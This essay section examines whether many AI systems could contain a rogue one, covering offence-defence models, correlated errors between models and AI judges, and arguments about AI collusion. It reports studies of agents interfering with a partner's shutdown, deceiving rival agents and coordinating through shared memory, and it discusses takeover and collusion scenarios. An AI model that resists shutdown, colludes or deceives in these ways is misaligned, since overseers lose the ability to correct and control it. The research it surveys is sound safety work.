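The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that in two important kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. The balance is therefore not always a fixed property of a technology, though writers often treat it as one.

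Their simplest example is a search for zero-days, flaws in software that its developers don't know about. Suppose that a program contains N flaws. The attacker searches with effort A and the defender with effort D, in units that each yield one discovery on average. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number is:

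Usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

With 100 flaws and an effort of 10 on each side, the attacker finds ten and the defender has already repaired about one of them, which leaves nine usable. At an effort of 50 each, the attacker has 25 usable flaws. At 90 each it has nine again, and at 100 it has none. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more usable ones. Eventually the defender has found so many that few are left to exploit.

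A ground invasion follows the same pattern. A small army can't defend a whole border, so the invader can mass its troops at a weak point. If both armies are much larger, the defender gains the advantage because it can hold every point in strength. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the Normandy landings might have failed if both sides had had far more troops, because Germany could have defended every beach where it thought a landing plausible.

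They then give four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, fully protecting any one point must defeat an attack there. Second, the defender must have the resources to fully protect every point. Third, if the defender invests less than that, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Fourth, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and do real harm if it succeeds at even one.

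Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its target and the defender fires one at each missile, ten missiles produce one hit on average, and a thousand produce a hundred. The defender can't just keep adding interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

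The flaw-finding example is encouraging for AI in the long run, because Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that automated tools would favour defenders if the tools could find the great majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. The short run is more worrying, because they think the effect could go either way. More searching helps attackers at first, but different automated tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders repair the flaws that attackers were about to use.

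The formula can also be applied to nine cooperating systems. If a rogue system searches for flaws with an effort of 10 and nine others each add the same effort to a shared defence, the defenders' total is 90, and the rogue would be left with one usable flaw instead of nine. This large improvement depends on the defenders sharing what they find and everyone installing the repairs, and one flaw would still be enough for some attacks.

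### When one success is enough

Engineered disease is the usual example. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology". According to the essay, the asymmetry would shrink if everybody had ready access to vaccines and treatments, because an attacker would find it much harder to start a successful pandemic. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, so their findings don't show whether enough investment would eventually favour the defence here.

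Barak's critics tested his argument on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. One commenter thought about fifty experts could in principle build them, and that most people would probably die as a result. Another thought they would be too hard to build and that the threat could ultimately be countered. Barak said he was no biologist, but that five thousand experts preparing defences should have a good chance against fifty attackers. The first commenter replied that even more than five thousand might be needed to keep deaths below 30 per cent. Antibiotics might keep some people alive, but they would not save most large plants, including crops.

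None of them had data to settle the disagreement, which is about how much more expertise defence takes than attack. That ratio determines how many well-behaved systems are needed to contain a rogue one. If defence takes a hundred times as much expertise, nine systems can't contain a tenth of equal ability, because containment would take at least a hundred well-behaved systems for every rogue, all working on defence. If it takes only five times as much, nine would be more than enough.

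Barak also expects attacks to become much harder as their scale increases. He guesses that destroying 99 per cent of the population is at least ten times as hard as destroying 90 per cent, so extinction would be extremely difficult. The commenter thought the factor was closer to two, and added that a rogue AI might not need to kill everyone to take over. If it began with 0.1 per cent of the world's resources and destroyed 99.95 per cent of everyone else's, it would hold about twice as much as all its surviving opponents together.

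Another of Barak's critics shares Scher's worry that defenders would need to develop a separate defence against each lethal invention in time. If they had a 90 per cent chance of coping with each of ten independent threats, they would cope with all ten only 35 per cent of the time. Barak answers that well-behaved systems would discover dangerous technologies first if they had most of the intelligence, which would give people time to prepare. That is plausible for inventions that take a lot of research, but less so for one that a small team could discover by chance.

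Even if one success is enough, an attacker may have to take many steps unnoticed to achieve it. Barak therefore puts more trust in detecting dangerous activity than in refusing dangerous requests, because someone who is refused can keep trying until one attempt works, while someone under surveillance has to escape notice every time. If each step carried an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, a plan with sixty steps would go unnoticed less than 5 per cent of the time, and a plan with five steps 77 per cent of the time. Even the commenter who raised mirror bacteria thought that people might be able to win a war against a rogue AI, but suggested that a full biological defence might require everyone to live in sealed laboratories.

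### How close is close enough

Rival developers now often release models of similar ability within months of one another. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, a gap of months is short only if an attack takes longer. With a three-month lag, a year-long attack leaves the second system nine months to prepare its defence, but a week-long attack succeeds before the second system has finished its takeoff.

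Release dates are also a poor measure of the lag in the model, which is the time between one system beginning a takeoff and another doing so. A company may use a new system internally for some time before selling it, so its real lead could be longer than its public one. Two systems can also score equally on a general test but differ greatly in the skills that matter for an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to shrink as more developers enter the field and fill the gaps between leaders and followers, but to grow if ability advances in unpredictable jumps.

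Attack and defence times are even harder to estimate, because no AI system has yet tried to disable all its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that defence takes longer than attack and that the lag is also longer than an attack, but much of the support for the first claim comes from studies of cybersecurity at low levels of investment. History offers limited help. Some people take comfort from the lack of any long-run trend in the rate of deaths from war, despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between offence and defence, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight.

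Human control adds delays that the model doesn't include. The model's second system begins preparing a defence as soon as it can, but human operators may not ask for one if they see no threat. The systems that people control would also have to wait for a court order, a budget or a manager's approval, which a rogue system would not. Suppose two systems are equally advanced, and an attack by one needs 30 days of secret preparation. If people take 20 days to notice the threat, another 14 to agree on a response and 3 to carry it out, the defence is a week late.

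Operators could shorten these delays by doing much of the work beforehand. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend giving defenders a head start with automated tools that find and repair flaws before an attack begins. Limiting every system's access to computing power could also help. If an attack takes 40 days, and the defence takes 20 but starts 25 days after the attack, the attacker wins by five days. If scarcer computing power made both the attack and the defence take 50% longer but left the lag unchanged, the attack would take 60 days and the defence would be ready after 55. Operators could save more time by letting their systems respond to an attack without human approval, but they would have less chance to stop a system that had mistaken a harmless rival for a rogue.

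## How alike the systems are

If one of ten systems turns against people, the other nine can contain it only if the same cause has not affected them too. The simple model represents this risk with the correlation r, but its values for r were invented. Evidence about the real value comes from the economics of AI development, which may lead companies to build similar systems, and from experiments that compare the mistakes of existing models.

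### Reasons to expect shared alignment

Since 2020, AI safety researchers have debated whether advanced AI systems will have much the same alignment, so that most are aligned or most are misaligned. Those who expect this think it could happen even if no single company or system dominates, many organizations use AI, and progress is slow and steady.

Cost is the main reason to expect the systems to be alike. Training an advanced model will probably take far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has trained one can run a great many copies. Adapting a copy to a new job usually takes only fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples of that job. Most other organizations would find it cheaper to buy or license an existing model than to train their own.

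Some would still build their own, such as a government that didn't want to depend on another country's AI. But a failed training run would be very expensive, so a cautious builder would copy a method that had already worked, and even a bold one would borrow heavily from earlier work. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next. If the early systems are reasonably good at alignment research, their successors should have similar alignment, especially if developers fine-tune the old model to make the new one. Training will eventually become cheap enough for reckless developers to join in. By then, on this view, the leading systems will be too far ahead for the newcomers' models to pose much of a threat.

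If all this is right, aligned and misaligned systems will rarely exist at the same time. Aligned systems would then have few chances to contain misaligned ones, and the alignment of the first advanced system would matter enormously, even if progress were gradual. People might also get fewer warnings, because a misaligned system can wait to act if it expects its successor to share its aims. If it expects a successor with different aims, it has a reason to act early, when it may fail and alert everyone.

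Research on neural networks gives the argument modest support. When researchers train the same kind of network on different samples of data, the predictions diverge more as the networks get bigger, but beyond a certain size they become more alike. This may not hold for every design and task, and networks whose predictions differ only slightly could still differ greatly in alignment.

### Similar in what?

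Critics object that the argument doesn't distinguish between kinds of similarity. Developers may all use the same algorithms but fine-tune their models on very different data, because a model that drafts contracts and one that flies drones need different examples. If alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning, shared algorithms don't imply shared alignment. Still, some of these critics expect most systems to have similar alignment, because people will work hard to make all of them safe. But that effort gives no reason to expect the systems to fail together.

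Defenders of the argument reply that once a model is general enough to do everything its users want, fine-tuning mostly affects which of its abilities it uses. In their view, the earlier training that made the model general has already determined whether it tries to do what people ask or pursues something else, and some extra training on contracts won't change that. They think developers will probably all do that earlier training in much the same way. This reply assumes that advanced models will have fairly coherent objectives, which its proponents consider uncertain.

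The two sides also disagree about how developers would respond to failures. If developers changed their methods after an early system misbehaved, later systems would be better aligned than earlier ones, and so less similar to them. Defenders think many organizations would keep copying a method even after others had shown it to be unsafe.

Ten misaligned systems might also have ten different aims, since the reasons for expecting shared alignment don't show that misaligned systems would share an aim. The simple model would count them as ten failures on one occasion, but they might not act together. The argument about warnings would also be weaker, because a misaligned system gains little by waiting if its successor will have a different aim.

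### Counting shared mistakes

Researchers can compare models' mistakes much more easily than their aims. Counting how often two models agree is misleading because accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent.

To correct for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It compares two language models on multiple-choice questions, using the probability each model gives to each option. For each question, the researchers multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, the chance that the models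 would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities.

The next step is to calculate how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let each question have m options. Unrelated models are both right with chance a₁a₂. When both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option with chance 1/(m − 1), because CAPA assumes that unrelated models spread their errors evenly. This gives:

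Chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as much as unrelated models would, a negative value means that they agree less, and 1 means that they always agree.

For example, suppose two models each answer eight of ten questions correctly, with four options per question and complete confidence in every answer. The chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. CAPA then depends on which two questions each model gets wrong.

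| Where the errors fall | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Same two questions, same wrong options | 1.0 | 1 |
| Same two questions, different wrong options | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| Different questions | 0.6 | −0.15 |

All three pairs have the same accuracy, but only the models in the last pair would catch many of each other's mistakes. An older measure, error consistency, depends only on whether both models are right or both are wrong, so it gives the first two pairs the same score. CAPA also accounts for near-ties. If one model splits 51 to 49 between two options and the other splits 49 to 51, CAPA counts them as agreeing about half the time instead of never.

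### AI judges and similar models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study AI judges, which are models that mark other models' answers. They tested nine judges on 39 models, using 8,707 hard questions from fourteen subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers calculated each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge from the multiple-choice answers. The judges marked the answers in the model's own words right or wrong without seeing an answer key.

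All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because an accurate model should get good marks and will also tend to resemble a good judge. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they remained statistically significant for every judge. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, marked a much smaller Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 per cent of the time. But on the multiple-choice version, the Llama model was right 51 per cent of the time and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

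Shared errors are a problem for any plan in which AI systems check one another. A judge that has learned the same falsehood as the model it checks will accept the resulting error as correct. Choosing a judge from another company prevents a model from checking its own output, but it doesn't help if both companies' models have learned the same falsehood.

The same research suggests that models learn more from teachers unlike themselves. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on weaker models' answers, using twelve pairs of models and fifteen datasets. The strong models improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from their teachers'.

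Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading models become more alike as the models become more capable. If the trend continues, the most capable systems will be the most evenly matched and also the most likely to make the same mistakes. That would be a problem for the argument from rivalry, which depends on systems being evenly matched in ability but otherwise different. But the models studied date from around 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

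### The part that numbers cannot remove

A later experiment found a similar trend in simulated trading. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 scenarios in which to buy or sell an asset. The scenarios varied in how far the price was from the asset's true value, how the price had been moving, how volatile it was and what analysts thought.

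Any sensible trader buys an underpriced asset, so it is no concern when models all do so. The researchers therefore removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and value, then measured the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs had higher correlations. A regression on the pair's average capability and on whether the two models came from the same company explained 47 or 58 per cent of the variation in these correlations, depending on which capability score the researchers used. Capability was a significant predictor, but a shared company was not.

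Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated behaviour. The evidence for this is thin, because apparently only three of the 21 pairs of models came from the same company. Each model also appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can affect many of the results. The weakest model scored about 35 per cent on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, while the strongest scored 88, so part of the link between capability and correlated behaviour could be due to weak models trading erratically. That link is still more credible than the conclusion about providers, because Goel and colleagues also found it, with different models and a different task.

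Ross and colleagues also use a formula for how much correlated behaviour remains when many agents act together. Suppose that the unexplained part of each agent's behaviour has variance σ², and that the average correlation between two agents is ρ. The variance of the average over N agents combines N individual variances with N(N − 1) covariances, all divided by N². This simplifies to:

Variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

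The first term shrinks towards zero as agents are added. The second doesn't depend on N, so it is a floor, much like r·q in the simple model. In the trading experiment, the variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was about 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. With that correlation, eight agents would reduce the variance to about 0.0114, and a hundred would reduce it only to 0.0101. Eight independent agents would reduce it to 0.0026.

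Whether mixing models lowers the floor depends on where the correlation comes from. Ross and colleagues divide the unexplained variance into a part shared by models of one family, a part shared by all agents because of their common surroundings, and a part specific to each agent. If these made up 30, 20 and 50 per cent of the variance, the correlation would be 0.5 between two agents from the same family and 0.2 between two from different families. Using many families would remove the family part, but the part due to common surroundings, such as reading the same news, would remain.

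The researchers tested the effect of shared information in a simulated market. In each run, the AI traders all used the same language model, and any others traded at random. When the information was accurate, adding AI traders in place of random ones kept the price closer to the asset's true value. In each round, the researchers then told every AI trader, in the same false commentary, that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent above the true value. When all the traders were AI, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as when all of them traded at random.

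All the AI traders in a run were copies of one model, so this result doesn't show how a mixture of models would behave. The commentary also told them to trade on the lower estimate, and some may have just followed that instruction. The experiment does show that the same uniformity can help when the information is right and do harm when it is wrong.

### Models from rival companies

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three older models from different companies. Each model estimated the probability of a "yes" for 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and stayed about as high when Spiro left out 154 questions whose answers the models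 had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single forecaster with some noise.

That conclusion is too strong, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Two forecasters who independently picked numbers at random would both be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. If half the events happened and the guesses had a standard deviation of 0.2, the errors would have a correlation of about 0.86, which is higher than any correlation Spiro measured.

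All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of similarity. The models may have picked up such biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people's errors on Metaculus followed a similar pattern across topics, with a correlation of 0.87. But that figure comes from only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in questions resolved later.

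Some models are still less alike than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a kind of difference that would predict which models fail separately. They collected answers from 38 models to a hundred open-ended prompts and compared the texts by compressing them. A compression program saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. If two texts take up 100 bytes each when compressed separately and 130 when compressed together, the distance between them is (130 − 100)/100, or 0.3. If they had nothing in common, they would take up 200 bytes together and the distance would be 1.

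Tieman and Markou adjusted these distances so that texts wouldn't seem similar merely because they used the same characters. They then gave the models ten unrelated sets of test questions and counted how often each pair chose the same wrong answer. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, the pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 and those with the least similar writing scored 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the texts, which other researchers had used to measure diversity, predicted almost none of this agreement on their own.

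After the researchers controlled for capability and meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was −0.22, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.31 to −0.12. It was negative for all ten sets of questions, but clearly negative for only four. The effect is fairly small, and even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance. The measure could still help someone choose a varied set of models, because it requires only their output, not their weights.

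### Programs written separately

Engineers faced the same problem decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's output. A variant uses two programs and triggers a safeguard if they disagree. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement disconnected the system that controlled the wing flaps and slats. On Swedish railways, it turned the signals red. These safeguards work only if the programs rarely make the same mistake at the same time.

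In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

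Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and in some cases eight failed together. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson thought that people tend to make the same mistakes in the same difficult places, even when they work alone. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

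If the same tasks are hard for different systems, their failures will be correlated, even without any copying. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out the mathematics, which comes from earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee. If two systems fail independently on any given task, the chance that both fail on a random task is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their failure rates across tasks.

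Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that two programs each fail on 2 per cent of the easy tasks and 18 per cent of the hard ones. If their failures are independent within each group, they fail together on 0.04 per cent of the easy tasks and 3.24 per cent of the hard ones, which averages 1.64 per cent. Two programs with the same average failure rate of 10 per cent would fail together only 1 per cent of the time if their failures were independent across all tasks. If each program instead found easy what the other found hard, they would fail together 0.36 per cent of the time, so two systems with opposite strengths can do better than independent ones.

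In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with AI in place of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together 429 times in a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Most of the failures came from a few recurring mistakes, many of them on parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

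Combining the programs still helped a great deal, although correlation between their failures reduced the benefit. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three programs and let each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and about two thirds of the groups never failed.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of voting is lost when programs' failures are not independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, they had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three ways of wording the request. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When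 all the programs in a group came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible improvement. The choice of model mattered much more than the language or the wording, so groups of copies with different instructions would probably gain less than groups of different models.

Nogueira and colleagues also read some of the faulty code and found that programs failing different tests often contained the same underlying fault. Counts of shared failures may therefore understate how much the programs have in common.

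Two systems with different brand names can still have much in common. Ghanem lists six things they may share: training data, the base model, alignment methods, the surrounding software, the method of checking results, and the standard used to check them. Switching to another company changes the alignment methods and perhaps the base model, but usually leaves much of the training data the same. Systems with shared origins also share weaknesses to attack. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found that these shared weaknesses were more common among models trained on the outputs of the same teacher model.

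Ghanem suggests measuring independence for each pair of systems instead of inferring it from who made them. If one AI writes programs and another checks them, an auditor can compare how often the checker misses the writer's faults with how often it misses faults from other sources. A checker that missed 30 per cent of the writer's faults and 10 per cent of the others would have a ratio of 3, where 1 means independence. A mathematical proof or conventional software that tests for particular errors can be a more independent check than another language model, but only for the errors it covers, and neither helps if the specification is wrong.

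### When uniformity does little harm

Similar behaviour isn't always a disadvantage. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines the case in which every employer uses the same algorithm to rank job applicants. Critics fear that someone the algorithm ranks low would be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if there are a hundred applicants and ninety jobs, ten people will be left without work whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though a shared algorithm may change which ten. A shared algorithm could also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because the outcomes depend on a single ranking.

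Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously, which is that ninety algorithms can draw on more information than one because their separate errors partly cancel out. In principle, employers could keep this advantage by all using one algorithm that combines many, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this would be practical.

The point about jobs doesn't apply to AI catastrophes, where the number of people harmed can vary. When the number of jobs is fixed, one applicant's loss is another's gain, but a fault in every copy of a model can do far more damage than the same fault in one copy.

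If everyone used one AI model, thousands of testers could look for faults in it, and one repair could protect every copy. This benefit depends on the testers finding a fault before it causes harm, and AI judges similar to the model would be poorly suited to help them.

### From shared errors to shared aims

All these experiments measured errors in exam answers, forecasts, trades and programs. None tested whether the models were pursuing the same aims. A wrong answer in chemistry usually means that a model lacks some knowledge or that the question is misleading, so two models could share hundreds of such errors and still behave very differently when unsupervised. Models that rarely made the same factual mistake could also both learn to value approval over honesty if their developers rewarded them in similar ways.

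The measured correlations also differ in kind from r in the simple model. The experiments compare finished models across many questions. Estimating r would require comparing many possible outcomes of training to see how often two systems both turned out dangerous. Any two existing models provide only one such comparison, however many questions they answer, so the 0.48 from the trading experiment and the 0.77 average from the forecasting experiment are not estimates of r.

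More relevant evidence would come from testing separately trained models in situations where they could gain something by deceiving people or resisting correction. If two models each did so in 10 of 100 situations, and their behavior was independent, both would be expected to do so in about one. A much higher number would suggest that they shared the tendency, or at least that the same situations led both to behave this way. But a model might behave well because it detected the test, and two models that deceived people in the same situations might still have different goals.

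The causes of shared errors could also produce shared aims. Developers use overlapping data and copy one another's methods, and both affect a model's aims as well as its knowledge. But the experiments so far have measured only errors, so the case for expecting aligned or misaligned systems to arrive together rests mainly on the economic argument.

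## Whether AI systems side with each other or fight

Nine well-behaved systems protect people from a rogue tenth only if they act against it. They might instead ignore it, join it, or fight one another over something else while people suffer the damage. Collusion, in which AI systems cooperate against the wishes of the people responsible for them, could remove the whole advantage of having many systems, because ten rivals that agree to work together amount to one very powerful opponent. For years people had only arguments about whether this would happen, but by 2026 they also had evidence from experiments and one serious incident.

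### The argument that they would make a deal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, expects very capable systems to reach agreements with one another. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), he thinks each system would get at least as much of what it values by agreeing as by fighting. Ideally, the systems would read one another's code, negotiate, and adopt shared goals that reflected the deal. People couldn't join the deal because they couldn't predict the systems' reasoning well enough. There might then be a balance of power among the AI systems, but it wouldn't protect people.

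Two AI systems could each gain by joining forces against people even if they wanted completely different things. Suppose each values control of the future at 100 and being switched off at 0. If they join forces, they have a 90 per cent chance of winning and then split control equally, so joining is worth 45 to each. If one reports the other, people let the system that made the report keep running under supervision, which it values at only 20, so joining is the better choice.

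These numbers are invented, but they show where the argument could fail. Reporting becomes the better choice if the chance of winning falls below 40 per cent, if people offer a reward worth more than 45, or if a system thinks its partner is more than about 56 per cent likely to break the agreement and take everything.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* raises doubts about whether AI systems could trust each other. A system's values may not take the form of an explicit formula that another system could adopt, and a system might lie about what code it is running. Other critics point out that AI systems could also ally with people. If any two of three parties could defeat the third, one AI system might side with people against the other, especially if its aims were partly compatible with human aims. Yudkowsky again answers that AI systems could predict one another but people could not predict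 them. Nobody knows whether that would hold for systems built in different ways by different developers.

Both sides of this debate cite colonial history. European powers constantly fought one another and made alliances with local peoples, but those peoples seldom ended up better off for playing one coloniser against another. Conflict among AI systems would therefore not be enough to protect people, who could lose everything while the systems were still fighting.

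### Conditions that make collusion fragile

Drexler thinks people can prevent AI systems from colluding by choosing how to arrange them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that collusion gets harder as systems become more numerous and more varied in ability, knowledge and role. He has in mind systems that answer questions, not agents that act freely in the world. Some would propose plans, and others would be assigned to compete at finding faults in them, including dishonesty. People would then choose among the plans.

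According to Drexler, collusion is harder when AI systems are numerous and varied, communicate through narrow channels, know little about their circumstances and don't deal with one another repeatedly. It is also harder when any one system can stop it by refusing to take part or by revealing it. Using fixed models also helps prevent collusion, because a model that keeps no memory of earlier questions can't build a relationship with the others. Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to choose such arrangements anyway, since varied critics catch more errors and fixed models give more stable results.

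Having many AI systems helps most when one informer can stop a plot. If each of twenty systems has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one will is 64 per cent. The same calculation in the urn argument implies that having many projects is dangerous, but here one honest system is enough to protect people. Correlation between the systems' decisions weakens this protection. If the twenty are copies that always decide alike, the chance of exposure is only 5 per cent, and if r is 0.5 it is about 35 per cent.

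Critics object that copies of one model may have no reason to betray one another. They also doubt that anyone could restrict communication between models on the open internet, and they note that large models share a great deal of knowledge because they learn from much of the same text. Supporters reply that the argument requires only that some arrangement of systems can prevent collusion, and that designers can count several copies as a single source. This is a good answer to the claim that collusion is inevitable, but it is less reassuring if developers mostly sell general-purpose agents that work online because those are the most profitable.

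### When copies want different things

Some people who expect advanced AI systems to be similarly aligned also expect them to cooperate easily, because they would have similar designs and perhaps the same weights. If the systems were misaligned, they could all wait for the best moment and act at once, which is another reason to expect few warnings.

Others reply that humans are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate. Even exact copies can have conflicting interests if their aims refer to themselves or their owners. Two copies of a trading program, each instructed to maximize its owner's profit, will have conflicting goals whenever their owners compete. Those who expect easy cooperation accept that AI systems will have some such aims, but think the systems will still be far more alike than people are.

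The critics also doubt that warnings would be so rare. A misaligned system might be too incompetent to hide its deception, researchers might demonstrate the problem in a laboratory, or another AI system might expose it. Similarity between systems mainly affects whether another system would expose the deception. One reply is that similar systems could also act together, and a coordinated attempt is less likely to fail than a lone one.

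These positions make different assumptions about similarity, communication and repeated dealings.

| Position | Similarity | Communication | Repeated dealings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable systems make deals | Not necessary, since aims can differ | They can inspect or predict one another | Not necessary if agreements are reliable |
| Collusion is fragile | They differ in role, knowledge and aims | People can restrict it | People can keep decisions separate |
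| Near-identical systems act together | They share a design and have compatible aims | They need little, since each can predict the others | Not necessary |

### How present systems treat one another

Drexler asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested system. Current language models are poor examples of self-interested systems. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models on standard games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In studies of people, the rate of cooperation in this game ranges from 20 to 50 per cent. Each model either cooperated far more often than people do or never cooperated. People also tend to cooperate less as the game goes on, but only three of the twelve models did.

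Whether AI systems cooperate may also depend on who made them. According to 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say*, a study from Oxford and King's College London found that Google's models were ruthless in such games and OpenAI's were extremely cooperative. Experience with human cartels and informers is therefore a weak guide to how a mixed group of AI systems would behave. For example, a reward for informing may have little effect on a model that cooperates whatever the payoff.

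Restricting communication is also harder than it sounds, because agents can use a channel without being told it is one. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested agents that had not been told that other agents existed. Each had access to a memory store, which the instructions described as a convenience for its own work. When a list in the store showed an entry written by another agent, the agent went on to read another agent's entry in 213 of 215 trials, and in 280 of 286 with a second version of the software.

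The models differed much more in whether they wrote anything for others to find. When the work was interdependent, Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved an intermediate result in 100 trials, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50, and two smaller models did so every time. These results don't show that the agents intended to coordinate, but it is risky to assume that agents will stay separate just because nobody has told them about each other.

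Agents with rival interests don't necessarily deal honestly with each other either. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined competing trading agents that worked for separate owners and emailed each other. An automatic classifier marked 12.6 per cent of their 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims that the agents could have checked. Agents were more likely to send such an email when their stock was low or after receiving one.

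More capable models were no more or less likely to mislead others or to be targeted themselves. The experiment covers only one competitive setting, and only one person checked the classifier's output. Still, it gives no evidence that agents become more trustworthy partners as they become more capable, which the argument about deals seems to depend on.

### Protecting a partner from shutdown

Containing a rogue system may require other AI systems to help shut it down. The German trade site etailment reports that in a study of 17 models by researchers at Stuttgart and Oxford, agents interfered with a partner's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of runs, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. They interfered less often when the other agent was a stranger. The usual explanation that models resist shutdown to complete their tasks doesn't fit, because the agents had no unfinished work.

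Interference was more common when more agents were present or the shutdown seemed final. An explicit ban reduced it but didn't end it. Presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably, and giving the agents an unrelated task almost eliminated it. This is reassuring about agents doing ordinary jobs, but less so about AI systems that police other systems, because interference rose again when the agents' own task triggered the shutdown.

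Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) credits the study to Thilo Hagendorff's team. Hagendorff nevertheless considers alignment extremely successful so far. He makes an exception for groups of agents that set and pursue their own goals, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher Hagendorff*.

Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found related behaviour in all seven models they tested, according to a working paper reported by Fortune (2026). Google DeepMind researchers had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal, but Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Fortune (2026) in an earlier article that her team's prompts contained no such language. A follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, reproduced the behaviour in two software tools for running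 agents.

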